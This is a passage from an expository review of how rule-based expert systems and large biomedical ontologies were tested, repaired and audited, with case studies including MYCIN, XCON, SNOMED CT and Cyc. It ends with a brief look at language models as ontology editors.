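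The time required differed even more than the results. For each copy of GIBUS, a person needed about two hours to go through SACCO's reports, four hours for the completeness checker's and two days for the test results. At eight hours a day, that is roughly five faults found per hour with SACCO, two with the completeness checker and one every two hours with the test cases. SACCO's reports identify the rule that contains the anomaly. After a failed test, the researchers had to work back through the reasoning to find the cause, even though the tool had recorded every rule that fired.

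These figures leave out the time needed to learn the tools and to collect the knowledge the tools depend on. Two of the space agency's experts had given interviews of about four hours each so that a checker would know which facts were incompatible. The interviews produced little, partly because the system had been built so long before that the experts struggled to remember the details. The researchers therefore ran only the checks that depended least on such knowledge. Clancey had found the same problem with MYCIN's rules, since much of what a checker or maintainer would need was never written down.

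### Where the right answers came from

Each of the GIBUS tools needed a standard of correctness, and the researchers had no expert to provide one, so they used the original, working version of GIBUS. They ran each test case on the original and treated any different answer from a faulty copy as a failure. They also ignored any anomaly that appeared in both versions, which removed false alarms that a real maintainer would have had to investigate. To locate each fault, they consulted the project's documents, including a listing of the rules in another programming language.

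A team building a new system has no correct copy to compare it with, so the study probably overstates how many faults the tools would find in practice, although Preece and colleagues point out that a real expert might have suggested better test cases. Comparison with the original would have exposed even a tiny numerical difference that a person might overlook, yet the wrong numbers went undetected.

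Plant and Preece (1996), in their editorial for a special issue on verification and validation, name two main difficulties in testing an expert system: covering enough of the system and deciding whether its answers are acceptable. Shwe, Tu and Fagan dealt with the second difficulty in ONCOCIN by building a separate model of the task to produce the expected answers. This is practical when written protocols determine most of the answers, but the separate model may contain its own mistakes. O'Keefe and O'Leary give the harder example of a system that writes a page of tax advice. Comparing that page with a human adviser's takes considerable expertise, and it may be hard even to say how much the two differ.

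In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) evaluated MYCIN on ten patients with meningitis. For each patient they collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, those of five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford and three less experienced people, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the prescriptions without knowing who or what had produced them.

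The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists. With eight judges and ten patients, MYCIN received 52 favourable judgments out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, a difference too small to mean much. But the evaluation showed that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as the people whose knowledge it was meant to capture.

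The evaluation was much less useful for finding faults. The judges rejected more than a third of the prescriptions even from the highest-rated Stanford specialist. The specialists may often have been wrong, or experts at different hospitals may have had different standards, and the evaluation offered no independent way to tell which. The same doubt applies to the 28 unfavourable judgments of MYCIN. Changing a rule to satisfy one judge might have led to a prescription that another judge would reject.

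Yu and colleagues also checked whether the recommended drugs covered every treatable organism, a standard that left less room for opinion. MYCIN's recommendations always did. This check can expose a dangerous omission, but it cannot show which of two adequate treatments is better.

### Faults that surfaced in use

Hospitals now use if-then rules on a much larger scale than in MYCIN's time. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that 41% of American hospitals with electronic records had a decision-support system in 2013. Many of the rules are simple reminders or warnings, such as that two drugs interact.

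Even a simple, correct rule can fail if the data it relies on are incomplete. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded physicians to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, because these patients are more vulnerable to certain infections. The reminder appeared if the operation was on the patient's problem list, a summary of current and past conditions. But 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation did not have it on that list, so the system gave no reminder for them. Neither reading the rule nor testing it on cases with complete problem lists would have revealed the problem. The hospital added a second program that prompted physicians to complete the list.

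*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) examines four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded physicians to check the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It began to fail after somebody changed the drug's internal code in another system, because the rule still looked for the old code. Patients whose records contained the old code continued to trigger the alert, so the number of alerts fell gradually, with no sudden drop to attract attention, and the fault lasted for more than three years.

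In another case, somebody accidentally edited a rule about screening children for lead, and its alerts stopped too. In the other two cases, a software upgrade set off many spurious alerts, and an error in an outside drug classification led the system to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking one.

Wright and colleagues conclude that it is particularly hard to detect when an alert fails to appear. Physicians can complain about an absurd recommendation they see, but they have no reason to suspect a missing one unless they already remember what the alert was supposed to remind them of.

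The researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds experienced them at least once a year. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower. But the causes Wright and colleagues list are ordinary events in any hospital, such as upgrades, new codes and accidental edits. Most of these causes lie outside the rule itself, where someone reading or checking the rule base would not look.

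In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron describes the system Colorado used to decide who could receive food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Programmers translating the law into code put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. Some rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain. Another made caseworkers ask applicants whether they were beggars. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

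An anomaly checker would have caught few rules that were false but consistent. Test cases would have exposed them only if somebody had looked up the correct answers in the law. Those answers were easier to obtain here than in MYCIN's evaluation because the law was published. A lawyer who could read the rules could have compared them with the law one by one. Citron recommends that agencies make such code public and test it before they rely on it.

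None of these researchers followed a single rule base from its first draft through years of use, so nobody knows what share of its faults each method would have found. Still, the evidence favours running the low-effort automatic checks first, because they found real errors in systems that had already passed their developers' tests. These checks were possible because the rules were written out, which also made flagged faults quick to locate. But only someone with knowledge from outside the rule base could recognize false rules such as Colorado's.

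## Whether repairs stayed contained as rule bases grew

A repair to a rule base should correct the cases it was meant to correct and leave the others unchanged. One of the fullest records of such repairs comes from XCON, the program Digital used to configure computers. Digital's customers could choose among hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. XCON took each order, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how the parts, typically about 90, fitted together.

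Digital had tried several times to automate this task with ordinary software and failed. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then wrote the program as a set of rules and called it R1.

### From 250 rules to 10,000

*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) reports that one mistake could lead to several new rules, because experts explaining what was wrong with the program's output usually mentioned related exceptions. The program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task. In late 1979, six experts checked its configurations for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital started using it in January 1980.

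| Date | Rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980 | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1982 | 2,000 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |
| September 1988 | 10,129 |

McDermott gives the counts up to 1980. The 1982 and 1983 counts come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on a review by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports the 6,200. The last figure comes from *Configuring the Computer System*, a University of Auckland course text. A 1984 article by Stephen Polit of Digital gives a count of 2,500, but he based it on a 1983 talk and may have used an older count.

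The fall from 750 to 500 rules came from a rewrite. McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months moving the program to OPS5, a new version of its rule language. They could have translated the rules in a few weeks, but they wanted to clean up what had accumulated. They removed about 100 rules that tested whether a step was complete, because those tests turned out not to be needed. The new language made another 50 rules unnecessary. The team eliminated about 150 more by removing redundancy, replacing groups of special rules with general ones, and simplifying the program's methods. They also added 50 rules, half of them for new abilities.

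So a fifth of the original rules were unnecessary after less than a year of additions, while the program's author was still in charge. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable but likely to make the knowledge base "convoluted" and harder to understand. He expected the program to need at least one more rewrite.

### A year to take over readable rules

Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes how Digital took over the program. The company formed a group to maintain it, but most members were engineers with no AI expertise, and none knew the rule language. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the program alone. By then the program had about 1,000 rules.

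That year overstates how long the maintainers took to understand the rules. McDermott says they took about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, after which they could make suitable changes when a fault appeared. Digital also spent several months deciding what the group should do and finding people to do it, some of whom arrived only towards the end of 1980.

But a maintainer who could read a rule still had to learn what it did within the program. McDermott prints one rule in English. It applies when the program is fitting modules into a box and has picked a multiplexer, a kind of module. Its eight conditions include whether the box has enough free slots. If they all hold, the rule starts another subtask, which checks for panel space, instead of placing the module. To find out what happens to the module, a maintainer has to know which rules belong to that subtask and what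 the program does when none of them applies.

The experts could not always tell how much knowledge a subtask needed. They assured McDermott that they had told him everything relevant to two of the subtasks, so he wrote those as ordinary procedures. The experts were mistaken, and the rewrite replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

Digital had to train people again when it took over XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff choose components, because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second system. It then set up a formal 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. The whole programme lasted about a year, as the first takeover had, which suggests that Digital considered this a normal time for learning to maintain such a system.

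### How an added rule can disable another

Rules interact through the facts they share and through the engine's choice among the rules that apply. Suppose a cabinet has one bottom slot and two upper slots, and a small configuration program has two rules:

1. If a disk drive is waiting and an upper slot is empty, put the drive there and add a cable for it.
2. If a tape drive is waiting and the bottom slot is empty, put the drive there and add a cable for it.

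The manufacturer introduces a disk drive that is too heavy for the upper slots, so an engineer adds a rule:

3. If a disk drive is waiting, it is heavy and the bottom slot is empty, put the drive there.

When several rules apply, the engine picks the one with the most conditions. This is a simplified version of a policy that XCON relied on heavily, which favoured the rule that matched more of the facts. A customer then orders one heavy disk drive and one tape drive:

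| | Before rule 3 | After rule 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy disk drive | upper slot, with cable | bottom slot, no cable |
| Tape drive | bottom slot, with cable | no slot, no cable |

Rule 3 is true and corrects the mistake it was written for. But it has three conditions, so the engine applies it before the others. The disk drive is then no longer waiting, so rule 1 never runs and the order lacks the cable that rule 1 would have added. The bottom slot is no longer empty, so rule 2 never runs either. The engineer has disabled two correct rules without editing them. Orders without a heavy drive would come out as before, so testing on those would not reveal the problem.

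This could happen at many more points in XCON. McDermott estimated that a typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. A change at an early step could alter facts that hundreds of later steps depended on. Ripple-down rules keep repairs contained in classification, but that does not carry over easily to a task like XCON's.

The Auckland text reprints, in English, a real XCON rule from Barker and O'Connor's *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). The rule puts a certain type of disk drive in a cabinet and has 14 conditions and five actions. Six of the conditions mainly control when the rule runs. One of them requires that no disk on a different kind of connection, the IDC bus, is still waiting for a place. According to a comment beside it, the rule must not run until all those disks have been configured.

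Suppose an engineer had added a new IDC disk to the list of components but forgotten to write a rule for placing it. On any order that included one, the new disk would have stayed unplaced, and this rule could never have placed the older drive. The symptom would have been a missing drive unrelated to the new product. A maintainer could trace the problem by asking which condition had failed, as an expert using TEIRESIAS did, but only after noticing that the drive was missing.

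McDermott had tried to limit such interactions by grouping rules by subtask, so that a rule about cabinets could run only while the program was working on cabinets. He reports that this worked well for large additions. In 1980, Digital's factories wanted a version of each incomplete order that left out any component with a missing prerequisite, so they could start assembly while asking the customer about the rest. Some customers also needed special arrangements of components. He and his colleagues added both abilities with virtually no change to the existing rules.

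The developers wrote about 100 rules for special arrangements. These rules applied at a relevant point in the configuration, changed some of the shared facts to suit the customer, and then let the ordinary rules continue. They could redirect the program because the ordinary rules relied on the same facts, which is also why one rule could accidentally disable another. However, McDermott was judging how easy the rules were to add, and he gives no count of configurations that went wrong because of them.

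### What RIME made explicit

By 1987, according to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. Digital was therefore writing a successor in a new rule language called RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit".

Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, attribute much of the difficulty to rules whose function nobody had specified. In the XCON rule for disk drives, for example, conditions about timing look just like conditions about hardware. Clancey had found the same mixture in MYCIN, where a plan for diagnosis was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions.

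In RIME, developers divided the task into small areas and gave each rule a stated job within its area. A rule could propose an action, rule out a proposal, carry out the chosen action or check whether the work was finished. In the cabinet example, rules 1 to 3 would only propose where to put a drive. A separate rule would add a cable after any drive had gone in, including the heavy one. The program would also have both proposals for the bottom slot before it acted on either, so the engineers could write a rule for choosing between them, but somebody would still have to realize that the tape drive needed another cabinet.

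Yen and colleagues built CLASP, a system that separates what a rule does from the ways of doing it. One rule might call for displaying a car's status when the driver opens the door, while separate entries describe how to warn about low tyre pressure or low brake fluid. For each operation, the developer states how the program should choose among the entries that apply. It might use all of them, which is sensible for warnings, or only the most specific.

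New entries in CLASP can still interfere with older knowledge. Unless the developer chooses otherwise, CLASP follows any declared preferences, then picks the most specific entry, and finally the most recently defined one. A new entry therefore displaces an old one if the two are equally specific and nobody has declared a preference. A maintainer can at least find out why, because the policy for choosing between entries is written down with the operation. Yen and colleagues explain the benefits with a simple example and do not report any trial with maintainers.

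The evidence for RIME is not much stronger. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential to make maintenance easier while Digital was still writing the new version, so they could not yet compare years of repairs in the two languages. XCON's growth to 10,129 rules by September 1988 is also inconclusive, because it might mean that Digital could now add rules more easily, that it sold more products, or that the new language needed more rules to do the same work.

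### New products and wrong rules

Half of XCON's rules reportedly changed each year, but most of the changes probably reflected new products rather than errors in the rules. Wright (1993), discussing software for configuring products, cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's *product knowledge* changed each year. Digital kept introducing computers and components, and any system that described them would have needed updating, whether it was written as rules, ordinary code or a printed manual.

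McDermott's figures for 1980 separate the two causes. The program gained about 350 rules between June and December. About 250 gave it new abilities, including the two described above and planning how to lay out cabinets in a customer's room. Only about 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing.

The reports themselves give a rough idea of how often the rules were wrong. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed a report on about 40% of orders. An engineer examined each one and assigned it to one of five causes, which turned out to be about equally common:

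- The description of a component was wrong.
- A configuration rule was wrong.
- A configuration rule was missing.
- Somebody had entered the order incorrectly.
- There was no problem, and the person who filed the report was confused.

If each cause accounted for exactly a fifth of the reports, wrong rules, missing rules and wrong component descriptions each affected about 8% of orders. A checker or careful reader looking only at the rules would then have missed a third of the system's real faults. According to KubeDojo's summary of the four-year review, wrong and missing rules could later become rare while product changes and missing component descriptions kept causing problems.

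A new product can also make a correct rule wrong. The rule for disk drives lists five computer models it does not apply to. If Digital had introduced a sixth model that needed to be exempt, the rule would have wrongly applied to it until somebody extended the list. A maintainer would have had to find this rule and every other rule with a similar list.

The amount of change is therefore poor evidence of how many errors the rules had. The growing difficulty of making changes is better evidence of whether repairs stayed contained, because a rule added for a new disk drive can disable other rules as easily as one added to correct a mistake.

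### Better results from a system that was harder to change

XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and reached an accuracy of 95–98%, according to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. In 1980, if the five causes were equally common, the rules or component data were at fault in about 24% of orders. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that XCON improved greatly while its rule base grew about sevenfold.

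The program also saved about $25 million a year, according to the Middlesex page. The Auckland text gives Digital's own figure of about $40 million, mainly from avoiding the cost of wrong configurations. Digital spent many millions on the system, which also needed expensive rewriting, according to the Middlesex page. Still, the company is unlikely to have expanded XCON for most of a decade if repairs had usually done more harm than good.

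A system can keep improving even if its repairs are badly contained. Suppose a rule base has *F* faults and each repair removes one but introduces *p* new ones on average. Repairing the new faults introduces more, so the total number of repairs is *F*(1 + *p* + *p*² + …), or *F*/(1 − *p*) if *p* is less than 1. Starting with 100 faults, maintainers need about 111 repairs if *p* is 0.1, 200 if it is 0.5 and 500 if it is 0.8. The system ends up equally good in each case, but the last takes about 4.5 times as many repairs as the first.

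This would explain how XCON could perform satisfactorily while becoming harder to change, although nobody seems to have published a value for *p*. Alternatively, the maintainers may have introduced few faults because they spent longer and longer studying the rules before each change, or they may have caught most of the new faults in testing. In any of these cases, Digital needed more work from trained people to keep XCON accurate, and the accuracy figures alone do not show how much.

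### A knowledge base made of disease profiles

Medical knowledge changes too, but diseases are not replaced every few years as a manufacturer's products are. INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers, Harry Pople and others began building at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, is therefore a useful comparison. It covered more than 500 diseases in internal medicine, and its successor, QMR, used the same knowledge base.

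Each disease has a profile that lists its associated findings, such as symptoms and test results. Each finding has two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. Correcting the hepatitis profile does not alter any other disease's profile or prevent the program from considering other diseases.

The repair is still not fully contained, because the program ranks diseases by their scores. Suppose a patient scores 60 for hepatitis and 50 for gallstones. If an editor raises the weight of one of the patient's findings in the gallstones profile, and this adds 15 points to the gallstones score, gallstones moves to the top even if the patient has hepatitis. But the editor knows to look for side effects among patients with that finding. In XCON, by contrast, a new disk drive could leave a tape drive without a slot.

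Profiles are also easier to check against an outside source, since most of their content should be in the medical literature. Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1993), in *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*, asked seven internists to each write a profile of the same disease, an abscess next to the kidney, working independently from the same 109 articles. The internists chose the same findings far more often than they would have by chance, and were most likely to agree on findings that most patients with the disease have.

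Unlike the geologists in Shaw's study, the internists had a common set of articles and a fixed format, which probably explains much of their agreement. The agreement suggests that a maintainer who did not write a profile can check it if the sources are available, whereas MYCIN's maintainers mostly had to ask the original authors. It does not prove that the profiles were correct, since all seven internists could have repeated a mistake in the literature.

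### Why most early systems fell out of use

If poorly contained repairs had been the main weakness of expert systems, we would expect companies to have abandoned the systems because they could no longer keep them correct. In *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?*, Grandon Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to find out what had happened to commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

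Gill found that the most important causes of these systems' failure seemed to be managerial: users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the organization's priorities changed. Technical performance and cost were generally not the cause. The end of PEIRS, the ripple-down system, fits this pattern.

That counts against the view that rule bases failed because they grew too complex, but two of Gill's causes are closely related to maintenance. A company that loses its developers and struggles to hand the system over to maintainers is in the position Digital was in during 1980, usually without Carnegie Mellon to help. "Changed priorities" may also include some maintenance problems, because a manager's decision that a system is no longer worth maintaining is also a change in priorities. A survey of people's recollections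 cannot easily separate these explanations.

The loss of developers counts particularly against the idea that readable rules are enough. If a new engineer could learn everything necessary from the rules, anyone who knew the language and the subject could replace the developers. Digital kept XCON going for years after McDermott's team handed it over, but it trained each new group of maintainers for about a year.

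## Whether formal logic made large ontologies easier to correct

XCON's engineers could disable a correct rule just by adding another one. This can't happen in an ontology written in a description logic, because its statements have no firing order and a new statement can add conclusions but never cancel old ones. After each edit, a reasoner can also recompute the whole hierarchy of concepts, so an editor can see which classifications have changed. Such an ontology should therefore be easier to correct than other kinds of written-out knowledge.

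### From an impossible concept to four statements

Suppose a medical ontology has these four statements among thousands of others:

1. Diabetes is a disorder of the pancreas.
2. Every disorder of the pancreas is a disorder of the abdomen.
3. Diabetes is a systemic disorder, meaning one that affects the whole body.
4. No systemic disorder is a disorder of the abdomen.

To test the concept of diabetes, the reasoner assumes that one case of it exists and applies the statements to that case. Statements 1 and 2 imply that the case is a disorder of the abdomen. Statement 3 implies that it is systemic, and statement 4 implies that a systemic disorder is not a disorder of the abdomen. In the notation introduced earlier, *D^I* ⊆ *P^I* ⊆ *A^I* and *D^I* ⊆ *S^I*, but *A^I* and *S^I* share no members. *D^I* is therefore empty in every model, and the reasoner flags diabetes as unsatisfiable.

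Diabetes exists, so at least one statement is wrong. To find the candidates, a debugging tool looks for a justification, which is a set of statements that together imply the conclusion but no longer do if any one of them is removed. A simple method is to delete the ontology's statements one at a time and rerun the reasoner after each deletion. If diabetes is still unsatisfiable, the statement stays out; otherwise it goes back in. The statements left at the end are a justification. This takes 10,000 runs for an ontology of 10,000 statements, but a tool can avoid most of them by deleting large blocks first.

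Here the method leaves the four statements above, and removing any one of them would make diabetes possible again. An editor might delete statement 1 on the grounds that diabetes is really a disorder of metabolism. A search for patients with pancreatic disorders would then miss those with diabetes. Another editor might delete statement 4, because a disease can affect the whole body and still have a site in the abdomen. A search for abdominal disorders would then return every patient with diabetes. Either repair would make the ontology consistent. The reasoner can list the consequences of each, but the editors have to decide what physicians mean by the site of a disease.

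A conclusion can also have several justifications. Suppose somebody has also written that diabetes is a disorder of the islets of Langerhans, and that disorders of the islets are disorders of the abdomen. Deleting statement 1 is no longer enough, because the second justification remains. A repair has to break every justification, and deleting either statement 3 or statement 4 would break both. A tool that searches for the smallest repair would propose one of those two deletions, regardless of the medical facts. The number of justifications can grow very fast. If a conclusion depends on a chain of ten steps, and either of two statements can support each step, there are 2^10, or 1,024, justifications.

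People also have to understand the justifications. Kalyanpur, Parsia and Sirin added justifications to an ontology editor called Swoop in the mid-2000s, and people in a small user study debugged faster with them than without. *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (Horridge and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which students of OWL, the standard ontology language, read short sets of statements and judged whether a conclusion followed. The students often got the harder ones wrong.

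One reason is that OWL's terms do not always mean what a reader expects. *A Terminological and Ontological Analysis of the NCI Thesaurus* (Ceusters, Smith and Goldberg, 2005) discusses a statement that human organs are located only in body regions. In OWL, this is true even of an organ that has no location. By the same logic, every middle lobe of the left lung is made of green cheese, because the left lung has no middle lobe.

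### Mistakes that contradict nothing

The reasoner could flag diabetes only because somebody had written statement 4. Without it, the ontology would classify diabetes as a disorder of the abdomen and nothing would look wrong. Statements like this, which rule something out, are rare in some large ontologies. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (Feng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 26 of the 11,454 terms in the 2023 release of the Disease Ontology were involved in one. In Uberon, an ontology of anatomy, 973 of about 10,500 terms were.

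A reasoner also needs formal definitions. Ceusters and his co-authors found that 33,720 of the 37,261 concepts in the NCI Thesaurus, the US National Cancer Institute's vocabulary for cancer research, had a description but no full formal definition. The reasoner could therefore place new material automatically under fewer than a tenth of the concepts. The three auditors also found mistakes in classification, such as three substances classified as "Unclassified Drugs and Chemicals". They read the thesaurus entry by entry, from the top down, and stopped once they had found at least one violation of each principle they were checking, so their audit shows what kinds of mistake exist but not how common they are.

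An earlier audit of SNOMED CT, the terminology for health records, relied more on software. Ceusters, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Mistakes in Medical Ontologies*, compared its terms with LinKBase, a larger medical ontology. A program ranked how closely SNOMED CT's concepts were related to a given term, and people investigated rankings that looked odd. "Neoplasm of heart", for instance, was surprisingly far from "neoplasm of heart and/or pericardium", which ought to include it. Two of the four auditors worked for the company that built LinKBase, so they had a reason to find fault, but anyone can check their examples:

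| What SNOMED CT contained | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| An examination of the chest under a type of instrument | A statement that no procedure is an instrument |
| A hernia repair under hernias | A statement that no procedure is a disease |
| Nodules of the palm "with no contracture" under contractures | A formal treatment of "no" |
| A nerve in the leg under both the thigh and the lower leg | A theory of how body parts connect |

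A few general statements would have let a reasoner catch the first two errors. Other mistakes were harder to rule out in advance. Somebody had linked a contracture of the palm to tissue in the sole, so the reasoner validly inferred that the contracture was a disease of the foot. A vein of the labia was classified as a vein of the head, probably because a program had confused two meanings of "labia".

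The audit also found 8,746 concepts that seemed to duplicate others. A reasoner can recognize duplicates if their definitions are equivalent, but SNOMED CT's editors had defined "open fracture of head of femur" and "open fracture head, femur" differently. By December 2025 the editors had withdrawn 38,888 concepts as duplicates and another 32,800 as ambiguous, according to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*. The terminology had over 378,000 concepts by then, and more than 200 scripts tested each release. Those scripts mainly check that the files and entries follow SNOMED CT's own rules, so a medically false statement can pass.

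### Diabetes in the abdomen

SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen. Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011), in *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, discovered this when they tried to use its hierarchies in two practical projects. They started from a published list of common diagnoses and looked at where the reasoner had placed each one. Myocardial infarction (heart attack) was missing from ischemic heart disease, the group of conditions caused by poor blood supply to the heart. The arteries of the foot were classified as part of the abdomen. These classifications were logically consistent, but a physician could see at once that they were wrong.

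Most of the problems were systematic, and some came from the way SNOMED CT represents anatomy. It has one concept for an entire finger, one for a part of a finger, and a "structure" concept that covers both. The scheme lets the reasoner infer that an injury to a finger is an injury to the upper limb, which is correct. But editors have to choose the right concept every time, and one who links an amputation to the "structure" concept instead of the entire finger makes the loss of a finger count as an amputation of the upper limb.

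The reasoner had spread these errors, but Rector and colleagues also needed it to correct them. In many cases, they could find the root cause only by altering a suspected statement, reclassifying and seeing what changed. They report that their corrections had the intended effects "and not others". This is much better evidence that repairs had no unintended effects than anything available for XCON, although the researchers were checking their own corrections. They also expected that fixing a root error would usually fix similar errors elsewhere in SNOMED CT, because the reasoner spreads corrections in the same way it spreads errors.

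An editor can still remove a wrong classification without correcting the error that caused it. The 2003 audit found a wedge fracture of a vertebra classified under collapse of a *lumbar* vertebra, because somebody had entered the lower back as its site. The next release no longer had the wrong classification, but the site was still wrong.

Rector and colleagues' work took less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team could check the whole list of common diagnoses in under two years. But the team would need people who understood both medicine and description logic. They also advised maintainers to keep tests for every known problem and for unintended effects, and to run them after each major set of changes. Although every consequence could be derived, someone still had to write down which ones were wanted.

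### How often the experts found errors

Reviewing hundreds of thousands of concepts by hand is impractical, so auditors have looked for ways to pick out the suspicious ones. Halper, Perl and colleagues (2017), in *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies*, describe programs that group concepts according to which kinds of relationship they have. Some concepts fall under two groups at once. A mature brain tumour of childhood, for example, may belong with both the mature tumours and the childhood tumours. Experts reviewed these overlapping concepts and others for comparison, and people responsible for the ontologies confirmed many of the errors:

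| Part of the ontology | Errors in overlapping concepts | Errors in other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT, specimens (2009) | 55% | 29% |
| SNOMED CT, bleeding | 39% | 9% |
| Gene Ontology, biological processes | 30% | 22% |
| Uberon | 29% | 11% |
| NCI Thesaurus, tumours (moderate or severe errors only) | 16% | 10% |

About a fifth of the specimen concepts overlapped. If the rates in the table held throughout, about 34% of all specimen concepts had an error (0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 29%). The more groups a concept belonged to, the more likely it was to have an error. In the bleeding hierarchy, the error rate was 27% for concepts in two groups, 41% for three, and 64% for four or more.

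These errors range from a missing link to a wrong body part, and the rates depend on what the reviewers counted. *Detecting Role Errors in the Gene Hierarchy of the NCI Thesaurus* reports errors in about 75% of the gene concepts, including missing relationships. The harmonized framework includes an audit of 58 Canadian additions to SNOMED CT, in which one reviewer found possible problems in 38, some as minor as a missing key word in a name. When he described ten of the problems to two colleagues, the three agreed on the category of only six. A formal language makes the statements exact, but reviewers can still disagree about what is wrong with them.

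Corrections did not steadily reduce the number of errors either. Halper and colleagues reviewed overlapping specimen concepts in the 2004 and 2009 releases of SNOMED CT and found as many faulty concepts in the second as in the first, though the errors were different. The editors had corrected the old errors but accidentally introduced new ones in the process, and they had also added new concepts that contained errors. In twenty years of research, the group had never seen an ontology with every error corrected.

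Later results suggest some improvement. *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* reports that an expert found problems in 14 of 100 specimen concepts chosen at random from the 2018 release, excluding overlapping concepts. The comparable figure for 2009 was 29%. The reviewers were different, so part of the drop may reflect a more lenient standard.

Many known errors also last for years. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 812 missing links between concepts from six earlier studies. Programs had proposed them, mostly from patterns in the concepts' names, and one or two experts had confirmed each. By September 2023, SNOMED CT included 368 of them. Of 67 links in the March 2022 version that a physician had confirmed were wrong, 48 were still there eighteen months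 later. The figures do not show whether the editors disagreed with the remaining reports, had not yet reviewed them or never received them.

These errors affect research on patients. For example, one missing link should have classified phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein, an inflamed vein in the leg, as a kind of phlebitis of the tibial vein. Suppose a search for the broader condition finds 90 patients but misses ten who have only the narrower diagnosis. Its recall, the share of relevant patients it finds, is then 90%, and searches for still broader conditions may miss the same ten people. Hao and colleagues tested hundreds of such errors on the records of about 7 million American patients. Missing links significantly reduced recall, and wrong links significantly reduced precision, the share of retrieved patients who were relevant.

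### Cyc and its separate contexts

Cyc's builders took on a much wider subject than medicine. In his 1995 article *A Large-Scale Investment in Knowledge Infrastructure*, Douglas Lenat estimated that the project had taken a person-century of work and produced about a million hand-written statements. That is 10,000 statements per person per year, or one every twelve minutes of an eight-hour working day, including time for checking.

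Cyc had too many statements for anyone to keep them consistent as a single theory, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Cyc's builders therefore divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories. The statement that vampires exist can be true in a microtheory about Bram Stoker's *Dracula* and false in one about the real world. If ist(*m*, *p*) means that statement *p* holds in microtheory *m*, then ist(*novel*, *p*) and ist(*world*, not *p*) do not conflict. A new statement has to be consistent only with its own microtheory and the more general ones that microtheory inherits from.

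Microtheories stop a contradiction in one subject from affecting the others, but they also make some contradictions harder to find. If two editors enter different dates for the same battle in unrelated microtheories, no consistency check will compare the two dates.

It is hard to say how well this worked, because most of Cyc was closed to outsiders, who could not measure its overall error rate or follow how it changed. Auditors of SNOMED CT, by contrast, could sample the entire terminology and publish what they found. In 1995, Lenat left open how far people could get with something simpler than Cyc, and wrote that experience would settle the question. Thirty years later, Chaudhri and colleagues think it still has not been settled conclusively, though they note that other methods have made great progress on many of the tasks Cyc was meant for, including translation and understanding speech.

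### Language models as editors and auditors

Experts' time was the scarcest resource in all these projects, and researchers now hope that language models can do some of the experts' work. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a model achieved an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.97 on a classification task used to build an ontology, while human annotators scored 0.68. The annotators then reviewed 16 cases in which they had disagreed with the model and decided that the model had been right in all of them.

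However, they could see the model's detailed reasoning when they decided, and they spent only about a minute on each case, so a fluent explanation may have persuaded some of them. A review of disagreements also cannot find mistakes that the model and the people both made. The paper nevertheless recommends accepting the model's confident answers automatically and sending only the doubtful ones to an expert.

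Models have done worse when building an ontology from scratch. In *Scientific knowledge graph and ontology generation using open large language models*, two experts checked a random sample of the hierarchical relationships that models had produced and judged 64.5% correct. They saw no clear pattern in the errors, so an editor could not write a simple check to remove them.

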